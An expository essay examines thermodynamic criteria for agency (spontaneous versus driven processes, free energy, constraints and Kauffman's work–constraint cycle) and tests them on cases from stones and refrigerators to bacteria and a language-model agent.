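# Work, constraint and self-maintenance as marks of agency

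## The question and the physics it needs

Agency is the capacity of a system to act rather than merely undergo what happens to it. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which systems have it. Some accounts define agency in terms of thermodynamics, the physics of energy, heat and work. On these accounts, an agent is a physical system that uses energy in a particular way, and the task is to specify that way.

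In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) asked what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf, and later writers took up the question in this form. People who see a bacterium swim towards a higher concentration of glucose say that it is going to get food, and so that it is acting on its own behalf. Yet the bacterium is "just" a physical system, like a stone rolling downhill, and nobody supposes that the stone is going to get anything. In a short statement for the website Edge, Kauffman added that physics has no "doings", only happenings. He proposed there that a system acting on its own behalf must replicate and perform a thermodynamic work cycle, but said that he was not sure of this.

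There is still no consensus on when a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent, according to *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026). A report from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) begins with a film from the late 1950s in which a human immune cell crawls among red blood cells after a single zigzagging bacterium, catches it and engulfs it. The film is hard to describe without the word "chase", but biology has no widely accepted theory that would justify using it.

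In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a whispered word, which carries about 10⁻⁹ joules of sound energy but can set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing the same bodies there by outside force would take 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ joules. The gap arises partly because the whisper only triggers the journey, while food and fuel supply the energy. A mousetrap also turns a light touch into a violent movement, but it does not load its own spring. Explaining exactly what loading its own spring would involve requires some physics.

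### Entropy, free energy and work

Under the first law of thermodynamics, energy can change form but cannot be created or destroyed. An isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, therefore keeps the same total energy. Some of that energy can become unusable, and entropy measures this loss.

*Entropy* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. The formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of these arrangements, all equally likely, and k is a constant. When a drop of food colouring spreads through a glass of water, the entropy rises, because the dye molecules can be arranged in far more ways throughout the glass than in a single drop.

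According to the *second law*, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, but entropy can fall in one part of the system if it rises by more elsewhere. When 1,000 joules of heat pass from a cup of coffee at 350 kelvin (77 °C) to a room at 295 kelvin (22 °C), the coffee loses 1,000/350, or about 2.9, joules per kelvin of entropy, and the room gains 1,000/295, or about 3.4. The total therefore rises, as the second law allows, even though the coffee's entropy falls. The idea that organisms must keep their own entropy low goes back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1944, and they can do so because they raise the entropy of their surroundings by more. *Beyond fatalism* (Merlo and Barandiaran, 2024) describes an organism as an open system, which takes in energy and matter, builds order inside itself and passes heat and waste to its surroundings.

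An isolated system is at *equilibrium* when its entropy has reached its maximum, and after that nothing in it visibly changes. Coffee left overnight comes to equilibrium with the air around it. Both are then at the same temperature, and no net heat flows between them.

A system can stay constant without being at equilibrium. *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2011) gives the example of a pot of water at a steady simmer, which keeps its temperature only because the burner supplies as much energy as the pot loses to the room. This is a *steady state away from equilibrium*, and if the burner is turned off, the water cools. *Stochastic mechano-chemical kinetics of molecular motors* (2012) gives a chemical example, in which one substance flows into a vessel at a rate J and turns into another, which flows out at the same rate. Both concentrations stay fixed, but the first substance still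 turns into the second at a net rate J. At equilibrium J would be zero. Such states exist only in open systems that consume energy, and the reactions in a living cell are typical examples.

Energy passes from one thing to another as *heat*, through the disordered jostling of molecules, or as *work*, through ordered movement. Someone who pushes down the handle of a bicycle pump does work on the air inside, since the handle and piston move together along one line. The compressed air gets hot, and heat passes through the barrel to the hand holding it. Kauffman favours the chemist Peter Atkins's definition of work as the constrained release of energy into relatively few degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways something can move. Energy can also be released without doing work. In an example from OpenStax's textbook chapter *16.1 Spontaneity*, gas rushes from a full flask into an empty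 one and does no work because nothing pushes back, whereas the same gas behind a piston would have moved a load.

How much work a change could do depends on the *thermodynamic free energy*, the part of a system's energy that can become work under given conditions. For changes at constant temperature and pressure chemists use the version due to the American Josiah Willard Gibbs:

G = H − TS

Here T is the absolute temperature, S the system's entropy and H its enthalpy, which is its internal energy plus the product of its pressure and volume. The modern name is Gibbs energy, as in IUPAC's *Gibbs energy (function), G* (2025), the standard entry for chemists. (Variational free energy, which appears in some theories of brains and organisms, is a statistical quantity and not an energy.)

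At constant temperature and pressure, the change in G is ΔG = ΔH − TΔS. The OpenStax textbook derives the meaning of this from the total entropy change, which is the system's change, ΔS, plus that of the surroundings. The surroundings receive the heat the system gives off, so their entropy changes by −ΔH/T. Multiplying the sum by −T gives ΔH − TΔS, which is ΔG. A fall in G therefore means a rise in total entropy, calculated from properties of the system alone. A change can go forward by itself if ΔG is negative, and only its reverse can if ΔG is positive. If ΔG is zero, the system is at equilibrium.

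The size of ΔG is the most work, apart from the work of expansion, that one could get out of a change when ΔG is negative, and the least that one would have to put in when it is positive. A flat torch battery, for example, has run out of free energy but still has most of its energy.

The sign of ΔG depends on conditions, as water shows. Vaporising a mole of liquid water (18 grams) takes 44.0 kilojoules of enthalpy and raises the water's entropy by 118.8 joules per kelvin. At 298 kelvin, or 25 °C, TΔS is 35.4 kilojoules, so ΔG is +8.6 kilojoules and the water does not boil. With the same enthalpy and entropy figures, ΔG reaches zero at about 370 kelvin, close to the measured boiling point of 373. Puddles still dry at 25 °C because the 8.6 kilojoules apply to vapour at a pressure of one bar. When the air holds much less vapour than that, ΔG for evaporation is negative.

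A *spontaneous* process goes forward with no supply of free energy from outside. A *driven* process happens only when it is coupled to another process that supplies free energy. Water runs downhill spontaneously but needs a pump to run uphill. A spontaneous process can be very slow. At ordinary pressure, diamond turns into graphite spontaneously, but too slowly for anyone to notice. The term also doesn't imply acting from within, as it does when we describe a person. A stone falls spontaneously, while a bacterium's swimming is driven, which is why thermodynamic accounts of agency start from this contrast.

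### What a criterion of agency must do

Kauffman remarked that definitions are neither true nor false but useful or useless. That leaves open what a definition of agency should be useful for. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) describes a tension that any definition faces. It has to capture what people already mean by the word, but it also has to be precise, and precise definitions easily turn out too narrow or too broad. At a minimum, a criterion should sort the clear cases correctly, counting a sugar-seeking bacterium as an agent but not a stone. If it does, it may overrule intuition on unclear cases.

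It should also give one answer per case, which can be difficult. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) sort systems into those that respond without memory, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. They list on/off thermostats among the memoryless systems but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same device, among the systems with memory. This inconsistency does not change their verdict on agency, since they reserve agency for systems whose rules change, but it shows how much a classification depends on exact definitions.

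A criterion for agency does not help if it already relies on the notion of an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues quote a well-known AI textbook that defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Someone unsure whether a thermostat is an agent will also be unsure whether it perceives or acts. Kauffman's phrase "on its own behalf" would have the same fault in a definition, though it is harmless in a question. Thermodynamic accounts have an advantage here because physicists define work and free energy without mentioning agents.

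There is much more dispute about whether the criterion can rest on the system itself rather than on the observer's interests. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. If an agent's boundary were like that, Barandiaran and colleagues argue, drawing it would take an observer, who is also an agent and whose boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. The regress proves only that some agent must do so, and the boundaries of other agents might still depend on it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object in a similar way to goals that a scientist assigns from outside, because information that serves such a goal has meaning for the scientist and not for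 the system.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no criterion for agency can be free of outside choices. To call a system an agent, they argue, someone must first decide where its boundary runs, which variables count as causes, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in its output count as adapting. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a stone fits the goal of rolling downhill, so something other than behaviour has to rule such goals out. Kagan and colleagues answer that agency would then be a property of perspective, not an objective feature of anything, which is a drawback of the view but does not refute it.

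Speed depends on a frame, and observers who state their frames agree about every speed, so frame dependence alone is not a decisive objection to agency. The more damaging claim is that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which Abel and colleagues support mainly with facts about inputs and outputs. They mention energy only in passing, when they note that a wall struck by a wrecking ball did not supply the energy for its own fall. Facts about where a system's energy comes from and what rebuilds its parts might narrow the choice of frame considerably, but are unlikely to remove it. Even Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who want a measure grounded in the system's own dynamics, must first pick a system, a timescale and a starting probability distribution. It is reasonable to ask that such choices be explicit and justified by how the system works.

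Researchers also disagree about whether agency comes in degrees. Abel and colleagues read the conditions in *Defining Agency* as all-or-none, so a system that lacks one of them is not an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson reject all-or-none attribution and distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, in an order that leaves some systems impossible to rank against each other. Either approach can work, but treating agency as a matter of degree, with no threshold, may mean attributing a trace of it to nearly everything. Anyone who sets a threshold without degrees has to explain what changes so abruptly there.

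### Necessary, sufficient, explanatory

Writers on agency often run together three claims about a criterion, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

If a property is *necessary* for agency, a single agent that lacks it refutes the claim. Kagan and colleagues claim only that rules that change with a system's activity are necessary. Barandiaran and colleagues use a gliding bird to argue against the idea that the energy for an action must come from the agent. The wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird only moves its wings slightly, yet its steering towards a target looks like an action. The example is evidence against requiring an agent to supply the energy for each action, but not against the weaker claim that an agent must do work at some time, since the bird's body is doing work throughout.

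A property is *sufficient* for agency if everything that has it is an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that persistence is not sufficient, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms governing that persistence have different origins.

A property can be necessary and sufficient for agency without explaining it. Suppose that all and only cellular organisms were agents. Then "contains ribosomes", which build proteins in every known cell, would pick out exactly the agents but not explain why they are agents. Merlo and Barandiaran make this point against attempts to derive purpose from the second law of thermodynamics. Heat leaks slowly from a closed house in winter and pours out once a window is open. Thermodynamics explains the flow in both cases, but not why the window was opened or why the house has a design that keeps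 heat in. On their view, thermodynamics determines what is possible for an organism, and other sciences have to explain its particular organisation.

### The test cases

The bacterium and the stone differ in so many ways at once that almost any criterion will separate them. Harder tests come from systems that share some features with each:

- a stone, lying still or rolling downhill;
- a refrigerator, which pumps heat from a cold space to a warm one on mains electricity;
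- a hurricane, which free energy flowing from warm ocean to cold atmosphere keeps going;
- a candle flame, which lasts as long as wax and air reach it;
- a thermostat, which switches a heater to hold a room near a set temperature;
- a dormant spore, a bacterium in a nearly inactive form that can revive after years;
- an active bacterium, which feeds, swims, repairs itself and divides;
- a robot, which senses and moves on power from a battery;
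- a language-model agent, a program in which a model trained on text chooses and carries out the steps of a task, such as searching files or running code, on computers that people power and maintain.

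## Processes that run on their own and processes that must be driven

In the simplest thermodynamic proposal, an agent is anything that makes things happen that would not happen spontaneously. By this definition a bacterium is an agent but a stone is not, because swimming, building proteins and gathering scarce sugar all require free energy. Biologists and philosophers have offered versions of this idea since 1920, and most have found they had to add something to it.

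### Working against equilibrium

In 1920, Ervin Bauer (1890–1938), a Hungarian pathologist who turned to theoretical biology, wrote that an organism is out of equilibrium with its environment and turns the energy it takes up into a state that "acts against the establishment of equilibrium" (quoted in Elek, *2013 Was the 75th Anniversary of Ervin Bauer's Death*). In his book *Theoretical Biology* (1935), he made this a law, stating that all living systems, and only living systems, are never at equilibrium and constantly spend their free energy on work against the equilibrium that physics and chemistry would otherwise bring about.

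Bauer reached the law by asking what a working machine lacks. Machines can share at least two features of living things. A wound clock, like a living thing, has a store of energy that lets it change even when its surroundings stay the same. Living things also do work that alters the effect of whatever acts on them. The force needed to drag a dead animal depends on its mass and on friction, while a live one pulls back or runs. An engineer could give a battery-powered cart a similar ability with a switch that raises the voltage whenever someone pushes it, but nobody would call the cart alive. Bauer found a better contrast between a spring and a muscle. When someone cuts the thread holding a stretched spring, the spring contracts once and somebody has to stretch it again. After a muscle contracts, processes inside it make it ready to contract again.

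Bauer's law therefore requires a system to do the work of keeping itself away from equilibrium, as an organism does. A simmering pot doesn't qualify, because a burner keeps it away from equilibrium. Elek reports another of Bauer's formulations from 1935, that a living system always works, as a whole, to maintain its own capacity for work.

Two of Bauer's claims are too strong. In 1920 he held that an organism must use all the energy it takes up to move away from equilibrium, but every organism loses much of its energy as heat. The claim that organisms constantly work to stay out of equilibrium also fits badly with a dormant spore, which is far from equilibrium but does almost no work to stay there. The spore lasts mainly because it decays slowly, as a diamond does. Bauer's law would have to either exclude the spore or require only the capacity to resume work.

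Bauer was defining life rather than agency, though he saw the two as close. *Bio-analog dissipative structures and principles of biological behavior* credits him with recognising that organisms are fundamentally behaving systems, and that a physics of life must therefore account for intentions and self-regulation. Few Western biologists read him. Elek says this is because the 1935 book came out in Russian and the Soviet authorities suppressed it, while the German booklet of 1920 offered laboratory biologists nothing they could use. English translations of two of his main works appeared in *The emergence of theoretical biology* (2024).

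### Whose energy, and which change

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings and classifies it by the source of its energy. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, even if it took that energy in earlier and stored it. Behaviour is *passive* if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, or if the object only controls energy that stays outside it, as when a bird soars.

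"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" makes active behaviour only the first division in its scheme. A clock is active because its spring or weight supplies its energy, but the paper classes it as purposeless because its hands move towards no final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is classed as purposeful, and signals from the target correct its course, an arrangement known as negative feedback. In this scheme, error correction, not energy, makes behaviour teleological, or goal-directed.

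The energy test gives strange results when applied strictly. It classes a soaring bird as passive, and since only active behaviour can be purposeful, the bird cannot be behaving purposefully even as it closes in on a carcass. A refrigerator is passive when it runs from the mains and active when it runs from a battery inside its case, although the compressor does the same thing. A robot also changes category when somebody plugs it in. The result depends on which side of a boundary the energy store lies, and someone has to draw that boundary before the test can be applied.

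Cybernetics, the study of control and communication that grew out of this work, soon stopped treating energy as important. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The signal is what matters in such a device. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, which looks back on these years, calls energy considerations immaterial because what went around the circuit was information.

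In *Incomplete Nature* (2011), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon distinguishes two kinds of change. A system undergoes *orthograde* change spontaneously, as its internal differences even out. It undergoes *contragrade* change only when another system's orthograde change forces it to, and Deacon calls this forcing work. A system's capacity to do work depends more on how unevenly its energy is distributed than on how much energy it has. A glass of water at 20 °C has about the same energy as one whose upper half is at 30 °C and lower half at 10 °C, but only the second could do any work as its temperature evens out.

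Deacon's terms "orthograde" and "contragrade" correspond roughly to "spontaneous" and "driven", but he applies them more widely. A flute can set a guitar string vibrating, and the vibration is contragrade because the string would otherwise have stayed still. *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature* (Logan, 2012) quotes Deacon's description of the second law as "the most basic orthograde process". Deacon builds further levels on this one, with spontaneous tendencies of their own. Healing is orthograde at the level of the whole organism, though its chemistry includes many contragrade steps. Whether a change is orthograde or contragrade therefore depends on the level being described.

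Contragrade change is also too common to distinguish agents from other things. For example, a branch that falls on one end of a plank can throw a pebble into the air from the other end. Deacon attributes purpose only to systems in which several processes stop one another from running down, such as the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system.

### Terminal states and target states

The most explicit argument from spontaneous change to purpose comes from García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*. It has roughly these steps:

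1. Many natural processes approach a definite end state. A ball thrown into the air comes to rest on the ground, two magnets pull each other closer until they touch, and sugar in tea spreads until the concentration is the same everywhere.
2. Such end states are *terminal*. Some variable has reached its maximum or minimum, and no further spontaneous change is possible. Nothing has to do work to push the system there.
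3. It takes work to make something change in a way that runs contrary to its spontaneous change.
4. A purposive process leads to a *target* state, which comes about because it has value for some beneficiary, whether or not things tended that way already. What identifies such a process is therefore less its end state than its course, which counters the spontaneous one.
5. The basic target of an organism is to stay far from equilibrium. The organism has to do work all the time to stay there, and if it fails, the disposition to do that work disappears as well.
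6. The organism therefore has something to gain or lose, and there is a standard of success and failure that no observer assigned to it.

Their everyday examples illustrate the fourth step. Lifting an object from the floor to a higher surface counters gravity, pulling magnets apart counters their attraction, and putting on a coat slows the loss of heat. Stirring sugar into tea is harder to fit in, because the sugar would have dissolved anyway, so the state the tea drinker wants is also the terminal state. García-Valdecasas and Deacon still count stirring as purposive, because it takes work to change the rate at which the sugar spreads.

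That reply makes the criterion much weaker. Wind does work on a lake and mixes oxygen into the water faster than diffusion would, but nobody thinks the wind is trying to. The coat raises a similar problem. Once it is on, it does no work, and a layer of snow slows heat loss from the ground in the same way. To exclude the wind and the snow, one has to appeal to the beneficiary in the fourth step.

All four examples also involve a person. Readers already know that people have purposes, so they will readily see purpose in the lifting, but a counterweight that raises the object counters gravity just as well as an arm does. The third step is sound physics, but it supports at most the claim that purposive systems must do work. The argument that organisms, unlike counterweights, have purposes depends on the last two steps.

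### One driven reaction in numbers

Chemistry supplies a cleaner case than lifting, because chemists can measure the spontaneous process and the driven one separately. Many cells attach a phosphate group to glucose soon after it enters, which keeps it from leaking out again. The free energy for this comes from ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a molecule that breaks down into ADP (adenosine diphosphate) and free phosphate. Under standard conditions, with the dissolved substances at one mole per litre and the solution at pH 7, the figures are:

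| Reaction | ΔG (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|
| glucose + phosphate → glucose 6-phosphate + water | +13.8 |
| ATP + water → ADP + phosphate | −30.5 |
| glucose + ATP → glucose 6-phosphate + ADP | −16.7 |

The third line is the sum of the first two, with the water and the free phosphate cancelling out. To see how much difference the sum makes, one can turn each figure into an equilibrium constant, K, which fixes the ratio of products to ingredients at equilibrium:

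K = e^(−ΔG/RT)

Here R is the gas constant, and RT is about 2.48 kJ/mol at 25 °C. For the first reaction K is about 0.004, so in a solution with 5 millimoles of phosphate per litre, the reaction stops when there is about one molecule of glucose 6-phosphate for every 50,000 of glucose. For the combined reaction K is about 840, so with equal amounts of ATP and ADP, it stops only when there are about 840 molecules of glucose 6-phosphate for each one of glucose.

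But adding two lines in a table does not make one reaction drive the other. In *Biochemical Coupling Through Emergent Conservation Laws*, Baez, Pollard and colleagues (2018) work through a general case in which a cell joins two molecules, X and Y, into one, XY. If ATP merely breaks down in the same vessel, the equilibrium ratio of XY to X and Y does not change, because the reactions proceed independently. An enzyme for the uphill reaction would not change the equilibrium either, because enzymes speed up a reaction and its reverse by the same factor.

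Cells open a joint route and speed it up. In the general case, ATP passes its phosphate to X, and Y then replaces the phosphate. Enzymes make these two steps so much faster than the separate reactions that the separate reactions hardly matter over short times. ATP then cannot break down unless X and Y join. Baez and colleagues describe this as an emergent conservation law, because the total number of Y molecules and free phosphates stays fixed while the separate reactions are negligible. Glucose is a simpler case, in which an enzyme moves the phosphate directly from ATP to the sugar. One ATP disappears for each glucose 6-phosphate that appears, so their total stays the same.

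Even if the reaction that joins X and Y is perfectly coupled to the breakdown of ATP, the ratio of XY to X and Y will be exactly what it would have been without ATP once all the reactions, including the slow ones, reach equilibrium. Cells avoid this by continually making new ATP, using energy from food or light. ATP can supply free energy only because this process keeps its concentration high and that of its products low.

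*Boltzmann's casino and the unbridgeable chasm in emergence of life research* (2023) argues that in every mechanism known in enough detail, the uphill event comes first and acts as a gate, so that ATP breaks down only after the work it is said to drive has taken place. The paper therefore rejects the common description among biochemists, in which ATP hands its energy over to the uphill process. The order of events matters for explaining molecular machines such as pumps, but it is less clear what it would mean for glucose, where one bond breaks and another forms in a single transfer. The free energy totals, which decide whether a process can go forward, are the same whichever description is right.

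### Uphill for which part?

The combined glucose reaction has a negative ΔG, so it is spontaneous. The same is true of every process that occurs at constant temperature and pressure without outside work, and a version of it is true of all other processes. Raising a one-kilogram bag by a metre, for example, takes about 10 joules of work. If the lifter's muscles are 25 per cent efficient, they use about 40 joules of free energy from food, and the other 30 end up as heat. The bag, the lifter and the food together have gone downhill, and the process is uphill only when the bag is considered on its own.

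This is a serious objection to any account on which agents do what would not happen spontaneously. If the boundary is wide enough, everything inside it happens spontaneously and nothing is an agent, but if it is narrow enough, almost anything pushed by its neighbour has undergone a driven change. Appealing to the second law doesn't avoid the problem. Logan quotes Deacon as writing that organisms successfully work against the law's degrading tendency, but this can only be true of a part of the world, because organisms raise total entropy like everything else. García-Valdecasas and Deacon exclude hurricanes because hurricanes do no work that opposes the increase of entropy, but organisms don't oppose the increase of total entropy either.

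The objection is stronger in the glucose case, because the enzyme moves phosphate directly from ATP to glucose, and neither free phosphate nor water takes part. The free energy increase of 13.8 kJ/mol is a step in the chemist's calculation and does not correspond to a separate event in the cell.

One can test whether one process drives another by disconnecting them and seeing whether the change stops or reverses. Without ATP, the glucose reaction stalls at one molecule in 50,000, and when a lifter lets go of a bag, it falls. The result depends on which part one chooses to look at, but given that choice, it is a matter of fact. The proposal can then be stated precisely enough to try out on cases: an agent is a system that drives changes in itself or its surroundings which would stop or reverse if it were disconnected from its supply of free energy.

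### Pumps that want nothing

A refrigerator easily passes the test for driving an uphill change, though it has no goal of its own in doing so. Suppose its inside is at 278 kelvin (5 °C) and the kitchen is at 295 kelvin (22 °C). Removing 1,000 joules of heat from the food compartment lowers the compartment's entropy by 1,000/278, or about 3.6, joules per kelvin. The kitchen's entropy must rise by at least that much, so the kitchen must receive at least 1,061 joules of heat, 61 of which come from the electricity. A real refrigerator might use 400 joules of electricity, in which case the kitchen's entropy rises by 1,400/295, or about 4.7, joules per kelvin. When the refrigerator is unplugged, heat flows back into the food.

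A hydraulic ram pump uses the energy of falling water to lift some of that water uphill, without a motor or a power station to drive it. Water from a stream runs down a pipe and out through a valve, speeding up until the flow pushes the valve shut. The moving water cannot stop at once, so the pressure jumps and forces some of it through a second valve and up a narrower pipe to a tank on the hill. Then the pressure drops, the second valve closes, the first falls open, and the cycle repeats, often about once a second. A hundred litres falling two metres release enough energy to raise ten litres by twenty metres at best, and a pump that is 60 per cent efficient raises six. The pump consists only of pipes and flap valves with water moving through them, and it can run for months with nobody near it.

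The criterion has the same problem when it is applied only to living matter, which excludes both machines. The sodium–potassium pump is a protein in the membranes of animal cells. For each ATP it breaks down, it moves three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in, each towards the side where that ion is already more concentrated. With typical concentrations and a membrane voltage of 70 millivolts, this takes about 44 kilojoules per mole of ATP. Breaking down ATP yields only 30.5 kilojoules per mole under standard conditions, and the pump works only because cells keep ATP so plentiful relative to its products that the yield is 50 kilojoules or more. The protein has no more of a goal than the ram pump has, and it doesn't need a cell to serve. Biochemists have put purified pumps into artificial membranes, where they go on moving ions as long as ATP lasts.

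So driving an uphill change is not sufficient for agency. The change an agent brings about also need not be uphill. A gull carries a mussel into the air and drops it onto rocks, and the fall breaks the shell. Someone in a stuffy room opens a window and lets the warmth out. When rain dilutes the water around a bacterium, water rushes into the cell and stretches its membrane. Channels in the membrane then open, and dissolved substances flow out spontaneously, down their gradient, which keeps the cell from bursting.

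The gull still had to carry the mussel up, opening a window takes muscular effort, and the bacterium spent free energy on building its channels. These facts preserve the modest claim that every agent does work at some time, but they separate the driven process from the action. Opening the beak supplies almost none of the energy that breaks the shell, and the bacterium may have built the channel long before the rain came.

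### Who built it, and who gains

These cases suggest asking where a process's *constraints* come from and who benefits from its result, instead of whether the process goes uphill. Constraints are structures, such as pipes, valves and membranes, that limit how a process can unfold and are still there afterwards. People made the refrigerator's compressor and seals, and people eat the food it keeps cold. The ram pump did not make its valves and gains nothing from raising water. A bacterium, by contrast, builds its own pumps and channels and would soon die without them. This approach works equally well for downhill processes, because a channel that lets substances out at the right moment is as much the bacterium's own work as a pump that brings them in. It also explains why an ion pump looks purposive inside a cell but not in an artificial membrane, since the purpose belongs to the cell.

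The term "benefit" could assume an agent without explaining what one is. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that the 1943 account failed because a goal must belong to some agent and the account never identified one. If only agents can benefit, a criterion for agency that mentions benefit is circular. García-Valdecasas and Deacon avoid this circularity by defining the beneficiary physically, as a disposition that continues to exist because of its own effects. For example, a cell's tendency to repair its membrane continues because the repaired membrane keeps the cell together. This definition doesn't mention agents, but persisting through one's own effects may not be enough to count as benefiting.

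The repaired proposal is harder to apply. Under the original, a chemist could quickly settle the matter for a single process by measuring ΔG. But an ion pump in a living cell and the same pump in an artificial membrane have the same free energy change if the concentrations and voltage are the same. To tell them apart, one has to know how the whole system came to have its parts and what would happen to it without them, which are questions about organisation and history.

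The repaired criterion is also less informative about particular actions. A heartbeat and a wave of the hand both use free energy and depend on parts that the body built and maintains, but only the wave is something a person does on purpose. The torpedo of 1943 fails the criterion, since it did not build its own steering and hitting the target destroys it. That may be the right result for torpedoes, but it is harder to accept for a person who lifts a stranger's suitcase onto a luggage rack. The lifting is clearly purposeful, yet it does nothing for the lifter's survival.

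## Work, constraint and Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent

The refrigerator, the ram pump and the ion pump all depend on constraints. For a gas, one can calculate how much difference a constraint makes.

### One gas, two expansions

Suppose one mole of an ideal gas at 298 kelvin (25 °C) fills a cylinder under a loaded piston, in a room at the same temperature. Somebody lightens the load a little at a time, so that the gas always pushes only slightly harder than the load pushes back. The pressure is RT/V, and adding up pressure times change in volume until the volume has doubled gives the work:

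W = RT ln 2

This is about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person two and a half metres.

Now suppose the same gas fills half of a rigid flask, the other half is empty, and somebody opens the partition. The gas again doubles its volume, but this time it does no work.

The gas ends with the same temperature, volume and energy in both cases, and only the surroundings differ. Its free energy has fallen by 1.7 kilojoules and its entropy has risen by R ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin. In the piston, molecules rebound from the retreating surface more slowly than they arrived, so the gas would cool if heat did not flow in from the room. The room loses 1.7 kilojoules of heat and 5.8 joules per kelvin of entropy, so total entropy stays the same, and the raised load stores enough energy to compress the gas again. In the flask, total entropy rises by 5.8 joules per kelvin, and compressing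 the gas again needs 1.7 kilojoules from another source.

The piston supplied none of this energy. It gave the gas one coordinated way to move something else, which is what Atkins meant by the constrained release of energy. *Propagating Organization*, a chapter of Kauffman's book *Investigations* (2000), gives another example. A cannon fires a ball into the ground, leaving a hole and some hot dirt. With the same energy from the gunpowder, the ball could instead turn a paddle wheel that winds up a rope, raising a bucket from a well and tipping the water into a pipe leading to a bean field.

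### Boundary conditions

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, saw this kind of restriction as the essence of a machine. In *Life's Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi (1968) argued that a machine works under two principles at once. The laws of physics and chemistry govern its materials and power supply, while its design restricts what they do so that they serve a purpose. He borrowed the physicists' term *boundary conditions* for such restrictions, which are facts that someone needs, in addition to the laws, to work out what will happen. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, for example, he had to choose the angle because the laws of mechanics did not determine it. When a machine breaks down, its parts still obey the same laws, but the restriction is gone.

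Polanyi thought organisms were like machines in that their structure harnesses chemistry. DNA was his main example. If chemical forces alone fixed the order of its bases, as they fix the pattern of atoms in a crystal, the molecule could not carry a message. Its chemistry must leave the order open, as the chemistry of ink and paper leaves open the order of words on a page. He concluded that neither machines nor organisms can be reduced to physics and chemistry.

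That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The laws of mechanics do not fix the height of a mountain either, and nobody thinks that mountains transcend physics. Polanyi set such cases aside because the boundaries found in geology and astronomy do not harness anything. But he based the distinction between the two kinds of boundary on what people are interested in. A cook cares about the soup rather than the saucepan, while an engineer cares about what the boundary does, and Polanyi allowed that a shift of attention can sometimes turn one kind into the other. Because his distinction depends on attention, it cannot settle whether a bacterium is an agent.

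There is also some doubt about whether constraints cause anything. The wall of a cylinder does not move, so it does no work on the gas. A complete description of the apparatus would list every atom and the forces between them, but no constraints. What counts as a constraint also depends on the timescale, since a glacier that confines a stream for a day itself flows over a century. One could conclude that constraints are only a convenient way of describing things.

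In *Propagating Organization*, a paper that shares its title with the earlier chapter, Kauffman, Logan and colleagues (2006) call constraints "partially causal". An enzyme that holds two molecules side by side makes them much more likely to join, although it supplies none of the energy. The two expansions support this view, because gas that starts in the same state does 1.7 kilojoules of work with the piston and none without it. The piston is a cause of the lifting in the everyday sense that it makes a difference to what happens. The fact that its atoms do the pushing is no objection, because a list of atoms would leave out bacteria too. A thermodynamic account of agency needs constraints to be causes only in this everyday sense, and does not need Polanyi's claim that they bring in principles additional to physics.

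### The work–constraint cycle

Polanyi did not explain where an organism's boundaries come from. Engineers shape the parts of a machine, but he thought that turning the blueprint in DNA into a body seemed to require causes beyond physics and chemistry. Kauffman asked where the cylinder and piston come from, since they are already in place when a textbook problem begins. Somebody did work to make them and to fit the piston inside the cylinder. So getting work out of energy requires constraints, which typically take work to make, and this relationship is called the *work–constraint cycle*.

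The word "typically" matters because the cycle could never have started if every constraint needed earlier work. Some constraints form spontaneously. In water, lipids, the fatty molecules of cell membranes, form double-layered sheets that close into hollow spheres. This arrangement has a lower free energy, so a cell does work to make its lipids but not to arrange them.

An engine in a factory may drive the lathe that shapes parts for other engines, but people have to organise this. In a cell the cycle can close on itself, as in a schematic example from Kauffman:

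1. The cell uses free energy to make lipids, which form a membrane.
2. Two small molecules, A and B, can react in three ways, giving C and D, or E, or F and G. When they dissolve in the membrane, their movements change, and so do the energy barriers that slow each reaction.
3. The cell does work to join amino acids into an enzyme, which lowers the barrier to only one of the reactions, the one that gives C and D.
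4. D drifts to a channel protein in the membrane, binds to it and gives up some energy, which opens the channel.
5. Ions flow in and can set off more work, some of which builds further constraints.

An enzyme is worth the energy needed to build it. A bacterium uses the equivalent of about four ATP molecules to add each amino acid to a protein, so an enzyme of 300 amino acids takes about 1,200. Many enzymes then process hundreds of molecules a second and come out of each reaction unchanged.

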